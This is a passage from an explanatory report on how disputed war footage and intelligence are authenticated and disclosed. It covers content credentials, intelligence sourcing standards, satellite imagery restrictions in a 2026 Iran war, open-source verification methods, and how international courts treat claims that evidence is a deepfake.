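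California's AI Transparency Act goes further. According to Young and colleagues, its duties for AI companies were to begin in August 2026 and those for large platforms in January 2027. The platforms will have to look for provenance data in a widely adopted format, keep it where technically feasible and show it to users. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state must let buyers choose whether to include such data.

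The platform rule could reduce the stripping of credentials, but Young and colleagues worry about how companies will comply. Older kinds of photo data, which anyone can edit, also follow widely adopted standards. If platforms display those alongside signed records, a forged date could look officially approved.

### Witnesses who can't safely sign

The details that would make a recording most convincing can also identify the person who made it. The guards who searched phones in Tehran would have learned much more from a signed file giving the time, place and device than from a picture of a pavement.

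Sometimes people disclose such details without knowing it. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells a scenario from a July 2026 WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to the credentials of every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel she has never opened.

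The scenario is invented, though around thirty experts reviewed the report. In *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), WITNESS expects harm to occur in three ways: governments misuse regulation, somebody takes control of the system's architecture, or developers implement the system badly. A law requiring every credential to name the picture's author would be a misuse of regulation. WITNESS argues that credentials should record how a picture was made, not who made it.

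C2PA's core specification does not require anyone's name, which can be added only through extensions, but details of the device can still help identify who took a picture. If a phone signs every picture with the same key, anyone with two of its pictures can tell they came from the same phone, and an innocent holiday photograph might lead the police to the phone's owner. Using a new key for each picture would prevent this. C2PA's guidance for developers also covers encrypting details of the capture device.

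A witness can instead give the full record to somebody she trusts. In an example from C2PA's explainer, a human rights defender films police violence and sends the signed file to an organisation, which removes the information about her before publishing the footage. The new manifest records that something was removed, as C2PA explains, so the public has to trust the organisation about what that was. A court could later ask to see the original in private. But a government might also seize the organisation's copy or order the organisation to hand it over.

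Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who wants to show that she works for an agency such as Reuters without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, so that nobody can force it to. Cryptographic methods let someone prove she belongs to a group without showing which member she is. But if one member signs a fake, the agency may not be able to find out who did it, and everyone's signature becomes a little less convincing.

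Alimardani and Rigot recommend ProofMode and Tella, phone apps that already let witnesses record evidence, encrypt it and decide what identifying data to attach. A witness might publish a video with only a signed statement that a camera recorded it, and share the location only with investigators. Such a statement would answer someone who called the photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz "AI slop", but it wouldn't prove that they were taken there. An app also can't do much for witnesses who think it too dangerous to take a picture, as the woman in Tehran did.

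### What signing does to unsigned evidence

If genuine recordings usually carry credentials, people may start to suspect the ones that don't. Young and colleagues think this could happen as credentials spread, and that it might harm citizens' footage of atrocities in particular. WITNESS fears that courts could dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic data. Governments and large news agencies would have cameras that sign recordings, but the people those governments bomb or those agencies cover would have old phones that don't.

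C2PA says it does not intend to create two tiers of media, but its FAQ gives an answer beginning with "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

That answer is better than it sounds, because the right inference depends on what share of genuine recordings would have reached the viewer with a signature. Suppose an analyst thinks a clip is three times as likely to be genuine as fake, then checks for credentials and finds none. If fakes never carry a trusted signature, the likelihood ratio of a missing signature, genuine to fake, is the share of genuine clips that arrive unsigned. The figures below are invented.

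| Situation | Genuine clips that arrive signed | Likelihood ratio of a missing signature | Her odds that the clip is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few local phones can sign | 2% | 0.98 | 2.9 to 1 (75%) |
| 80% of clips are signed, but platforms strip nine in ten | 8% | 0.92 | 2.8 to 1 (73%) |
| 80% of clips are signed, and platforms keep the signatures | 80% | 0.20 | 0.6 to 1 (38%) |

In the first two situations, which cover most war footage today, the missing signature gives her almost no reason to doubt the clip. This is the argument for treating a missing signature as neutral. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* likewise argues that in international trials, a missing credential cannot be enough to reject evidence that witnesses and victims recorded on ordinary devices.

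The third situation is a problem for reformers. When platforms strip credentials, they harm people who sign, but they also give everyone else an innocent explanation for having none. If platforms stop stripping them, as California's law intends, signed footage will become more convincing and unsigned footage less so. An analyst can limit the damage by estimating the percentage of people near the event who could have signed and dared to, rather than using the percentage of phones that sign worldwide. A denier will naturally quote the worldwide figure.

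Experiments suggest that credentials affect how much ordinary viewers trust an image, but that viewers don't always distinguish a harmless gap in the record from a sign of tampering. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, a 2026 study of more than 6,100 people, found that credentials on news images raised trust. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, a 2023 experiment with 595 people in Britain and the United States, found that participants tended to trust pictures and videos less when the record had a gap, and that their judgments sometimes moved further from the truth, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A gap may mean only that somebody used editing software that doesn't support credentials.

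Labelling fakes seems to make unlabelled content more believable. In a German experiment, *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found that people rated AI-generated images about 0.27 standard deviations less authentic when they were labelled. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. Laws that require AI companies to mark their output might therefore slightly help a witness whose video has no credentials, but they would also help a forger who had avoided the mark.

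None of the three experiments focused on unsigned footage from a war, where viewers already have a side and a reason to look for flaws. These viewers could treat a missing signature as proof of fakery, just as Saeed Ismail's accusers did with the garbled English on his blanket, even though both features are ordinary.

A missing signature deserves suspicion when the source could easily have provided one. If a defence ministry equips its soldiers with signing cameras, publishes signed videos of its successes and then releases an important clip of an attack without a signature, other governments should ask to see the original file. They should not hold a missing signature against a teenager who filmed the same attack from a window and may have had no way to sign the video.

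## How intelligence services establish and disclose the origin of evidence

An intelligence service that takes its own pictures has less need for a digital signature in the file, because it already knows where the file came from. It chose what its satellite photographed, recorded the time and received the data over an encrypted link. A forger would have to break into that system to plant a fake, which is much harder than posting a video. Convincing others that the picture is genuine is harder for the service, because proving where it came from may reveal how the service works.

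### Grades for sources and for information

NATO members and some other countries grade each item of intelligence with a letter for the source and a number for the information. According to *Admiralty Scale*, a summary written for software developers, the letters run from A, "completely reliable", to E, "unreliable", with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1, "confirmed by other sources", to 5, "improbable", with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge.

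Analysts should grade the source's reliability (the letter) and the information's credibility (the number) separately. A trusted informant may pass on a doubtful rumour (B4), and a habitual liar may report something that a satellite then confirms (E1). An anonymous video of an air strike starts as F6. Easier faking doesn't change the letter, because the source was already unknown, and other evidence can still improve the number. In practice, analysts tend to pick matching grades such as B2, so a trusted source's report may get a good number before anyone has checked it.

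A two-character code can't show why an analyst believes something, and US rules require more explanation. The National Intelligence University, which trains American analysts, traces these rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well agencies explain their uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, then issued detailed directives.

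ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Intelligence Community Directive 206, requires analysts to cite a source for each judgment that depends on one, preferably in its most original form. They must also describe what affects the source's credibility, such as motives, access to the information and possible deception. If they cite something that could disappear, such as a social media post, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis they may send a report without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

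Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets rules for how analysts reason. They must distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider other explanations. They must also use fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "almost certain" for 95% to 99%. They may not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the two are easy to confuse. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that the chance of an attack is only 50%. The original 2007 version did not define confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies used them inconsistently. A foreign government told that Washington has "high confidence" in a claim may therefore not know how much evidence supports it.

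### An intercepted call and a picture of tanks

Suppose a service has a recording of a general telling a colonel that his brigade will cross the border at dawn. If the recording came from an anonymous account, somebody may have cloned the general's voice. A call that the service's own antenna picked up from a military network is harder to fake, because a forger would have had to send the fake through that network, from a plausible place, and fool the colonel who answered. The service can also check which handset made the call, where it was, and whether the brigade then began to move.

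The call can still be misleading. SIDToday's *Coming Soon to GCHQ Reports Source Descriptors* (2005), a leaked newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, planned to label its intercepts. Each label would give the source's access to the information ("Direct", in the newsletter's example), its identity ("Admiral A to Captain B") and its reliability ("Uncertain"). In this example, there is no doubt that the admiral spoke to the captain and was in a position to know, but he may have been wrong, boasting or aware that someone was listening.

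Suppose the service's satellite now takes a picture of rows of tanks near the same border. Controlling the satellite protects the service against a forged image, but the tanks themselves could be decoys. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies put dummy landing craft in English harbours, sent radio messages for an army group that did not exist, and had double agents report on its units. German analysts could compare several kinds of evidence and find that they agreed, because the Allies had arranged them all. Comparing evidence from different collection methods helps only if no single deceiver controls everything those methods observe.

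An analyst would therefore look for evidence that would be hard to fake together. If the general mentioned a fuel depot and the next satellite pass shows tankers leaving it, a deceiver would have needed real tankers as well as a convincing call. Radar images can help distinguish metal vehicles from some inflatable ones, and pictures from the preceding weeks show when the vehicle tracks appeared.

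Proving that a picture of tanks is genuine does not show why the tanks are there. An exercise needs tanks about as much as an invasion does, so even a picture that everyone accepts as genuine may barely change the odds that the army will attack. Stored blood is stronger evidence of a planned attack, because it spoils and an exercise has little use for it. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine.

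### The disclosure dilemma

Outsiders need to know where evidence came from to judge it, but Directive 206 requires agencies to remove the sourcing from any analysis they publish. Readers with lower security clearances may get a version called a "tearline". ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) says this version must have the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods. A government may therefore give the least support for its conclusions to the people it most wants to convince.

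A state that catches another breaking the rules often wants to expose it, but may lose its source by doing so. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, and the Soviets then adopted ciphers that Britain couldn't break. Publishing an image can also reveal its source. When President Trump tweeted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad in August 2019, amateur satellite watchers used its shadows and viewing angle to identify the American spy satellite that had taken it.

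An intelligence service can blur a picture or paraphrase an intercepted call to hide what its equipment can do. This also removes detail that an expert would need to rule out forgery, and the accused state can cite that gap to dispute the evidence. In July 2014 the United States published satellite pictures that appeared to show artillery firing from Russia into Ukraine. Russia's Defence Ministry replied that their very low resolution made it impossible to prove them authentic.

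Those pictures came from DigitalGlobe, a commercial company. Citing commercial images reveals little about a government's own satellites, and outsiders can try to buy pictures of the same fields. But this works only for things a commercial satellite can photograph, not for a conversation or the inside of a building.

Allies can see better evidence in private than governments release publicly, if they promise to protect it. Because they can't publish that evidence, they have to ask their own public to trust them. Even the original evidence may not persuade an ally that remembers an earlier mistake.

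Carnegie and Carson focus mainly on showing evidence to a third party that can examine it and keep it secret. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they studied the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The agency's inspection powers and other factors also changed in those years, so better secrecy may not explain all of the change.

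In February 1993 the United States showed the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite pictures of suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, in North Korea. The pictures convinced the board, which demanded access to the sites, but North Korea refused an inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carnegie and Carson warn that sharing intelligence through an international body gives well-informed states a subtle influence, since they decide which violations the body hears about.

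### Four American disclosures

Several times, the United States has released secret evidence during a crisis to win over other governments. How well this worked depended heavily on whether anyone else could check the evidence.

| Disclosure | What Washington showed | Who else could check it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs of missile sites | The Soviet and Cuban governments | Moscow agreed within three days to remove the missiles |
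| Korean airliner, 1983 | Recordings of Soviet pilots | Japan, which had intercepted them, and the Soviet Union | Moscow admitted the shootdown the same day |
| Iraq, 2003 | Intercepted calls, satellite pictures and drawings | UN inspectors, in part | The United States invaded and found no weapons stockpiles |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Troop estimates, and a description of a planned fake video | Anyone with satellite pictures for the troops, but no outsider for the video | Russia invaded, and no video matching the description appeared |

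In the Security Council on 25 October 1962, the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, dismissed the American evidence of missiles in Cuba as false. He could point to an incident eighteen months earlier, when the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the UN a photograph of a bomber that Cuban defectors had supposedly flown. The CIA had painted the plane to look Cuban, apparently without Stevenson's knowledge. This time Stevenson challenged the Soviet Union to ask Cuba to let a UN team visit the missile sites. The challenge put the burden of proof on the governments that controlled access, and their refusal made the denial less believable.

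Allies had already seen the photographs privately. President de Gaulle reportedly told the American envoy that he didn't need to look at them before giving his support, and examined them afterwards. Publishing them gave away relatively little, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 spy plane in 1960 and knew what its cameras could do. Washington kept quiet about a more delicate source, the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky, whose missile manuals had helped analysts identify the weapons. The photographs made Moscow's denial hard for other governments to accept, but they did not force it to withdraw by themselves, since it also faced a naval blockade and the threat of war.

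On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin, killing 269 people. Moscow at first suggested that the airliner had flown on. On 6 September the American ambassador to the UN played the fighter pilots' radio calls to the Security Council, including one pilot's report that he had destroyed the target. The United States needed Japan's agreement to release the recording because a Japanese listening post had made it, and Moscow learned from the release which transmissions Japan could hear.

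The recording was authentic, but the Americans had described it wrongly. On 11 September the State Department issued a corrected transcript in which the pilot said he was firing cannon bursts, which Washington had previously denied. The tape also lacked most of what the controllers on the ground said, so it was much better evidence of who destroyed the aircraft than of what they thought it was. Moscow insisted that it had taken the airliner for a spy plane and vetoed a resolution deploring the attack.

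On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played recordings of intercepted calls between Iraqi officers to the Security Council. Nobody has shown that the calls were fake. In one, an officer passed on an instruction about "forbidden ammo" before a visit by inspectors. Powell read out an order to "clean out" certain areas, but in the State Department's own translation the officer asked only for an inspection of them. Both officers hiding chemical weapons and nervous officers checking for forgotten shells might have talked like this, so the calls were weak evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

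Powell's satellite pictures had a similar weakness. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council nine days later that movements at one of the sites could just as easily have been routine. The most alarming pictures were drawings of mobile biological laboratories, based on the account of an informant code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him, the CIA had not questioned him itself, and he later admitted inventing the story. A high source grade for the intercepts could not make up for Curveball's low grade, but Powell's audience heard all of the evidence as a single case from a man with a high reputation. Better authentication would not have helped, because the conclusion would still have been false even if an expert had certified every call and satellite picture as genuine.

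The memory of Iraq affected how allies received the warnings about Ukraine. From late 2021, American officials briefed allies and published an estimate that Russia might attack with up to 175,000 troops. French and German officials were briefed privately but still doubted that Putin would invade. Commercial satellite companies were publishing pictures of the troops' camps, so these officials could accept that the troops were there while disagreeing about their purpose.

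On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked State Department spokesman Ned Price for evidence. Price answered that his statement was the declassified information. He probably could not have shown more without helping Moscow find the source, but he was asking the public to accept a claim about fabrication on a government's word. When no such video appeared, outsiders couldn't tell whether the warning had stopped the plan, Russia had dropped it for other reasons, or the intelligence had been wrong.

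Such warnings can still be useful. Ukraine had warned before the war that Russia might circulate a deepfake, and Byman and colleagues note that Zelenskyy's office could point to that warning when the fake surrender video appeared in March. But a warning also prepares people to reject genuine footage. If shelling had killed civilians in a separatist town that February, Kyiv's supporters could have dismissed real footage of it as the video Washington had predicted.

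Byman and colleagues expect American intelligence officials to be tempted to make deepfakes themselves. They propose that several parts of the government weigh the drawbacks before any such operation. One drawback is that later disclosures would be harder to believe, as they were after Adlai Stevenson showed the UN a photo of a CIA bomber painted with Cuban markings in 1961.

### Signed government recordings

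In January 2025 the NSA and its Australian, British and Canadian partner agencies published guidance encouraging organisations to prepare for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin. The agencies recommended combining the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint, and cautioned that credentials would not solve the whole problem.

The guidance is about published media, not about declassifying intelligence. A defence ministry's digital signature does little to convince a rival that thinks the ministry is lying. A signature from a secret sensor would be more informative, but outsiders could check it only if they knew something about the sensor and trusted the agency that held the key.

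There is little public sign that any government has since relied on Content Credentials to prove a disputed intelligence claim. American agencies have addressed the origin of public material in a more traditional way, through citation. A December 2024 standard, listed by the Federation of American Scientists, covers how analysts should cite public, commercial and open-source information.

### Commercial satellite pictures in the Iran war

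Commercial satellite images let outsiders check a government's claims without its help. In Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026), arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis explains that investigators can use these images to connect several videos to one event and locate it. Early in the 2026 Iran war, reporters used them to examine the strike on the Minab school and the damage to American bases.

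Much of this material came from Planet Labs, which photographs most of the Earth's land every day. *Blind Spots* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives the dates when Planet restricted access. On 6 March Planet imposed a four-day delay on new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. On 4 April it began withholding pictures indefinitely, including those taken since about 9 March, though it said it might release some in the public interest. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet told customers the US government had asked all satellite companies to do this.

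This was a request, not an order. American satellite licences let the government make a company withhold pictures for national security, but the government has never formally used this power, known as "shutter control". It has other ways to persuade companies. Defence and intelligence contracts provided nearly 60% of Planet's revenue in one recent quarter, according to Michigan Public. Vantor, the other large American supplier, also restricted access but said it was following its own policy.

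The official reason was that Iran might use the pictures to find American troops. This fear is reasonable, since pictures of damaged radars can also show an enemy which ones it missed. But CJR reported in May that there was no evidence of Iran using pictures from American companies. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would have dealt with the targeting risk. He guessed that the indefinite ban had more to do with embarrassing discoveries, such as those at Minab.

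Human Rights Watch dated the graves at Minab with Planet pictures from 1 and 4 March, just before the restrictions took hold. If the strike had come two weeks later, those pictures might have been unavailable for months, leaving Araghchi's photograph with much less independent support. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the restrictions remove independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that his group could still reach findings but had to qualify them more carefully.

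Investigators found partial substitutes. Bellingcat looked for damage with radar data from a European satellite, and others bought pictures from Airbus. The Washington Post used pictures released by Iran, which said they showed more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Reporters compared them with older Planet pictures and less detailed ones from Copernicus, the European satellite programme, and they appeared genuine. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, including ten that Iran's pictures had not captured. Outsiders could believe authentic evidence from an interested government only because they had other pictures to compare it with.

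The Tehran Times published "before" and "after" satellite pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position, and found that the "after" picture was AI-generated. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) reported that the place was a naval base in Bahrain and that the picture contained Google's AI watermark. Genuine satellite pictures showed that Iran really had damaged that base. Without them, someone who exposed the fake might have concluded that the attack was invented too.

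The ban may not have kept pictures from Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran. Pictures from Chinese companies can be authentic, but an American official who dislikes what they show can easily dismiss them as enemy propaganda.

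Restrictions can also make the remaining pictures misleading as a group. Before it stopped, Vantor released some detailed pictures to the press, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. Each may have been accurate, but someone who saw only these would have learned little about damage to American bases. An observer in a third country has to consider which pictures a company would have released if the war had gone differently.

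Planet reopened its archive in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). The Russian-language *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reported that about 250,000 pictures showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. In November, however, the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in The New York Times that access to pictures of the region was only partly restored. Militarnyi's summary of their article says that the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) adds that Ballinger and Toombs feared for war crimes investigations and the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts, which could give officials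 more influence over commercially available pictures.

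## How investigators and courts test disputed recordings

Human rights investigators rarely have their own satellites or intercepted calls, so they often have to start with a video a stranger posted. The standard manual for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020. It explains how to find, save and check online material so that a court could use it years later.

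### One video, step by step

Suppose a 40-second clip on Telegram seems to show a missile hitting a market in a border town. The government accused of firing the missile says AI generated the clip.

An investigator first looks for the earliest copy of the video, searching in the local languages and noting the search terms that found it. Earlier copies have usually lost less detail to compression, and whoever posted first may know who was filming. OHCHR advises calling this copy the "first copy found online", because people may have shared the video in private groups before it appeared publicly. If a platform seems likely to delete the video, as platforms often do with graphic footage, she saves the best copy she has and keeps looking for a better one.

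An investigator saving an online video for possible use in court needs at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. She should also save the video file, any comments that help explain it, and details of the computer she used. Her software then calculates a hash of the file. She stores one copy untouched, works on another, and starts a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the evidence and what they did to it.

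The hash can rebut only the accusation that somebody changed the file after she saved it. If she saved the video at 11:00, a matching hash shows that the judges have the same file, but it would also match if the video was a fake that a forger had posted at 9:00. An entirely synthetic file can have a flawless chain of custody, as *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* points out. The word "authentic" can mislead here, because archivists use it for a file that has not changed since they collected it, and OHCHR notes that lawyers use it differently.

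The date of the hash can still be useful. If an archive can prove that it hashed a video in 2014, nobody made that video with a generator released in 2025. This protects footage that archives saved early in Syria's civil war, but not footage from 2026.

Next, the investigator works out where the camera was. She looks for features that a map or satellite image would also show, such as a minaret, a bend in the road or the spacing of electricity pylons. She also checks whether the account that posted the clip usually posts from that area, and whether its owner has ties to either side.

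Shadows can give the time of day. Suppose an investigator estimates that a lamp post is three-quarters as tall as its shadow is long. The sun is then about 37 degrees above the horizon, since the tangent of that angle is 0.75. At 35 degrees north in late March, the sun is at that height almost three hours before and after its midday peak. The shadow points north-west, so the sun was in the south-east and the time was about 9:10 a.m. solar time. If the investigator has misjudged the shadow's length by a tenth, the estimate will be off by about a quarter of an hour.

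The date is harder to establish this way, because the sun follows almost the same path in late September. Weather records, the leaves on the trees, or a shop that closed during the summer may help.

Checks like these are much better at exposing false captions than fakes that use genuine scenery, such as some of Russia's flag videos. To show that a missile struck, investigators need traces of the strike itself.

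A second video of the strike, filmed by a different person from another street, would help an investigator a great deal. Smoke should drift the same way in both videos, and the same cars should be in the road. Sound travels about 343 metres in a second, so if the bang comes three seconds after the flash, the camera was about a kilometre from the explosion. The investigator can check that distance against a map. If satellite companies are still releasing images, those from before and after the strike should show new damage.

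The Berkeley Protocol is a guide to online research, but an investigator's best corroboration may come from interviews. Interviewers normally ask what a witness saw before showing them the video, so that it doesn't shape their memory. Stallholders may know who died, and nurses may remember how many wounded people arrived. Approaching the person who filmed can put that person in danger. OHCHR says investigators should not use a false identity to get information from anyone.

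An investigator records every step, and her report should include evidence against her conclusion. The record matters a great deal in a dispute between hostile states, because an official who doesn't trust her can still check her work himself, for example by measuring a shadow in the recording.

Even if a recording passes all these tests, it may not show who was responsible. War crimes lawyers distinguish evidence that a crime happened from "linkage evidence", which connects it to the person who ordered it. To make that connection, an investigator would probably need orders, intercepted calls or an insider.

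### Suspected fakes that proved genuine

WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes disputed recordings from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups to forensic specialists. GIJN reported that about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips in the force's pilot phase. Roughly a third of submitted cases involve authentic recordings that someone has wrongly called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026).

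That is one of the few available figures for how often such claims are wrong, but it is rough. WITNESS does not say how many cases it covers, and the one-third figure includes honest confusion as well as lies by politicians. People also tend to submit recordings that are important and hard to judge. The figure therefore can't show what share of all fakery claims online is false.

One of the authentic recordings was a campaign speech by a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana, who had claimed it was doctored. Another was a leaked call in which Bolivia's former president, Evo Morales, seemed to be planning to disrupt an election. The experts had only a recording of the leaked file playing on another device. A linguist who spoke Spanish natively helped confirm that it was genuine by studying the call's speech rhythm and grammar (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception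 and Detection*).

In Georgia, a detector flagged a video submitted as evidence in a case against protesters. Experts found that the software had reacted to blurred areas and to a red circle drawn to highlight a detail. A court that relied on the detector alone might have rejected the video because of its annotations.

Wojciak and anlen say it is far harder to show that a recording is authentic than to show that it is fake. One impossible detail may expose a forgery, but a recording without one might still be the work of a careful forger. When a disputed recording seemed to feature the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team made its own AI clone of his voice and compared it with the recording. This method takes skill and plenty of genuine recordings of the speaker, which may not exist for a little-known colonel.

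War footage is especially hard to test because many detectors look for manipulated faces and are of little use on explosions. In June 2025 the force received a video of Israeli strikes on a street in Tehran. Somebody had made it by filming a monitor that was playing security-camera footage, so it lacked the original metadata and much of the fine detail that detectors examine.

### A proposal for the International Criminal Court

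The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, not states, but its judges may have to assess the same recordings that governments argue about. In August 2017, the court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos of executions. Gunmen killed him in 2021, before his lawyers could dispute the videos at trial.

Quick (2026) argues in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the ICC has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* explains that international criminal courts already consider where a digital file came from, who has held it and whether it fits the other evidence. These courts have less guidance on what to do when a lawyer says that a video might be a deepfake.

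In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Seyed Mohammad Sadegh Dashti of the University of Tehran proposes a three-stage procedure for that situation. Dashti reports that no ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind, so he applies the procedure to older cases, including al-Werfalli's.

Prosecutors offering a video of an execution would begin by showing who posted it, how investigators saved it, and what supports the claimed place and date. They would also have to disclose any Content Credentials, watermarks or AI labels, and any AI editing they knew of. The judges would expect more proof of authenticity for the only recording of an order to kill than for a clip showing what several witnesses have already described.

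A defence lawyer who wanted closer scrutiny would then have to give a reason specific to that video, but would not have to prove that it was fake. A missing original, a gap in the chain of custody, or two versions that don't match might be enough. Saying that AI can fake videos, pointing out that the file has no credentials, or producing an unexplained screenshot of a detector's score would not be enough.

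If the reason was good enough, the judges would order a review proportionate to the doubt and the video's importance. They might ask only for a better copy and the collection notes, or appoint an expert. Dashti would have them exclude a video only in exceptional circumstances, when it is central to the case and serious doubt remains. More often, they would admit it but give it less weight.

### The accused's right to stay silent

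The hardest question is whether judges may require the accused to give a reason for disputing a recording. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, the accused is presumed innocent and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt (article 66). Article 67 also protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal".

Dashti answers that giving a reason for extra scrutiny is different from rebutting the charge. If the accused gives no reason, or a poor one, the prosecution still has to prove its case, and his lawyers can still argue that the video deserves little weight. Prosecutors who call defence evidence synthetic would also have to give specific reasons. Dashti compares the requirement to the ICC's rule 79, which makes the defence give advance notice of an alibi but does not make the accused prove his innocence.

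The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a man with an alibi knows where he was, while an innocent man whose voice has been cloned may know only that he never said those words. His lawyers may find no flaw in an excellent forgery, so as fakes improve, this requirement could more often block the people it ought to help. Dashti's list of acceptable reasons includes a lack of corroboration for a central piece of evidence, which would help this man. Judges could reasonably add a detailed denial by the accused, such as a statement that he was in another city that day, though they could not require him to make one.

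The requirement may also stop fewer bad objections than Dashti hopes. Several of the reasons he would accept, including missing originals and unexplained compression, apply to most videos from a war. A competent lawyer could probably find such a reason for almost every clip, so judges would have to control the process by keeping their reviews short.

Defence lawyers would have good reason to call evidence fake, because making that claim takes much less work than answering it. Suppose prosecutors rely on 300 videos, and an expert needs two days for a full forensic examination of each. A lawyer could object to all of them in one paragraph, and the examinations would take 600 working days. If the lawyer had to give specific reasons, and could do so for only 30 videos, the examinations would take 60 days.

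The defence can also be at a disadvantage, because prosecutors usually hold the original file and can hire experts, while a defence team may be able to do neither. Dashti would accept a less detailed reason for an objection when the prosecution controls the information the defence needs, and would have the judges consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague. Otherwise, prosecutors could defeat objections by withholding the file.

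### Corfu Channel and the state that controls the site

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague decides disputes between states. It has few rules that exclude evidence, and its judges mostly decide how much weight each item deserves. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), they warned that many press reports of a fact may all come from one source. The same is true of reposted videos. The judges also gave particular weight to officials' statements that went against their own government's interests.

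The accused state often controls the place where the evidence is. The court faced this problem in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them, and Britain could not search Albanian offices or question Albanian coastguards.

The judges held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof. But such control can prevent the victim from getting direct proof, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

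The evidence met that standard. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British warships there that May. Experts the court sent to the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anybody laying the mines. The judges never established who had laid them, but by eleven votes to five they found Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

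The same reasoning could apply to a government that calls footage of a massacre on its own soil AI-generated and then refuses to let investigators in. The judges could rely more heavily on satellite images, refugees' accounts and the footage itself than they would if the accuser had been free to visit. The refusal would not prove the massacre, since states also keep outsiders away to protect military secrets.

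*Corfu Channel* is less useful when the accused state controls the records but not the site. In the Minab strike, for example, the United States holds the targeting files, but Iran controls the site. The ICJ can ask a state for documents and formally note a refusal, but it has been cautious about drawing conclusions from one. In *Corfu Channel* itself, Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges declined to infer anything from the refusal.

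### The Gambia v. Myanmar

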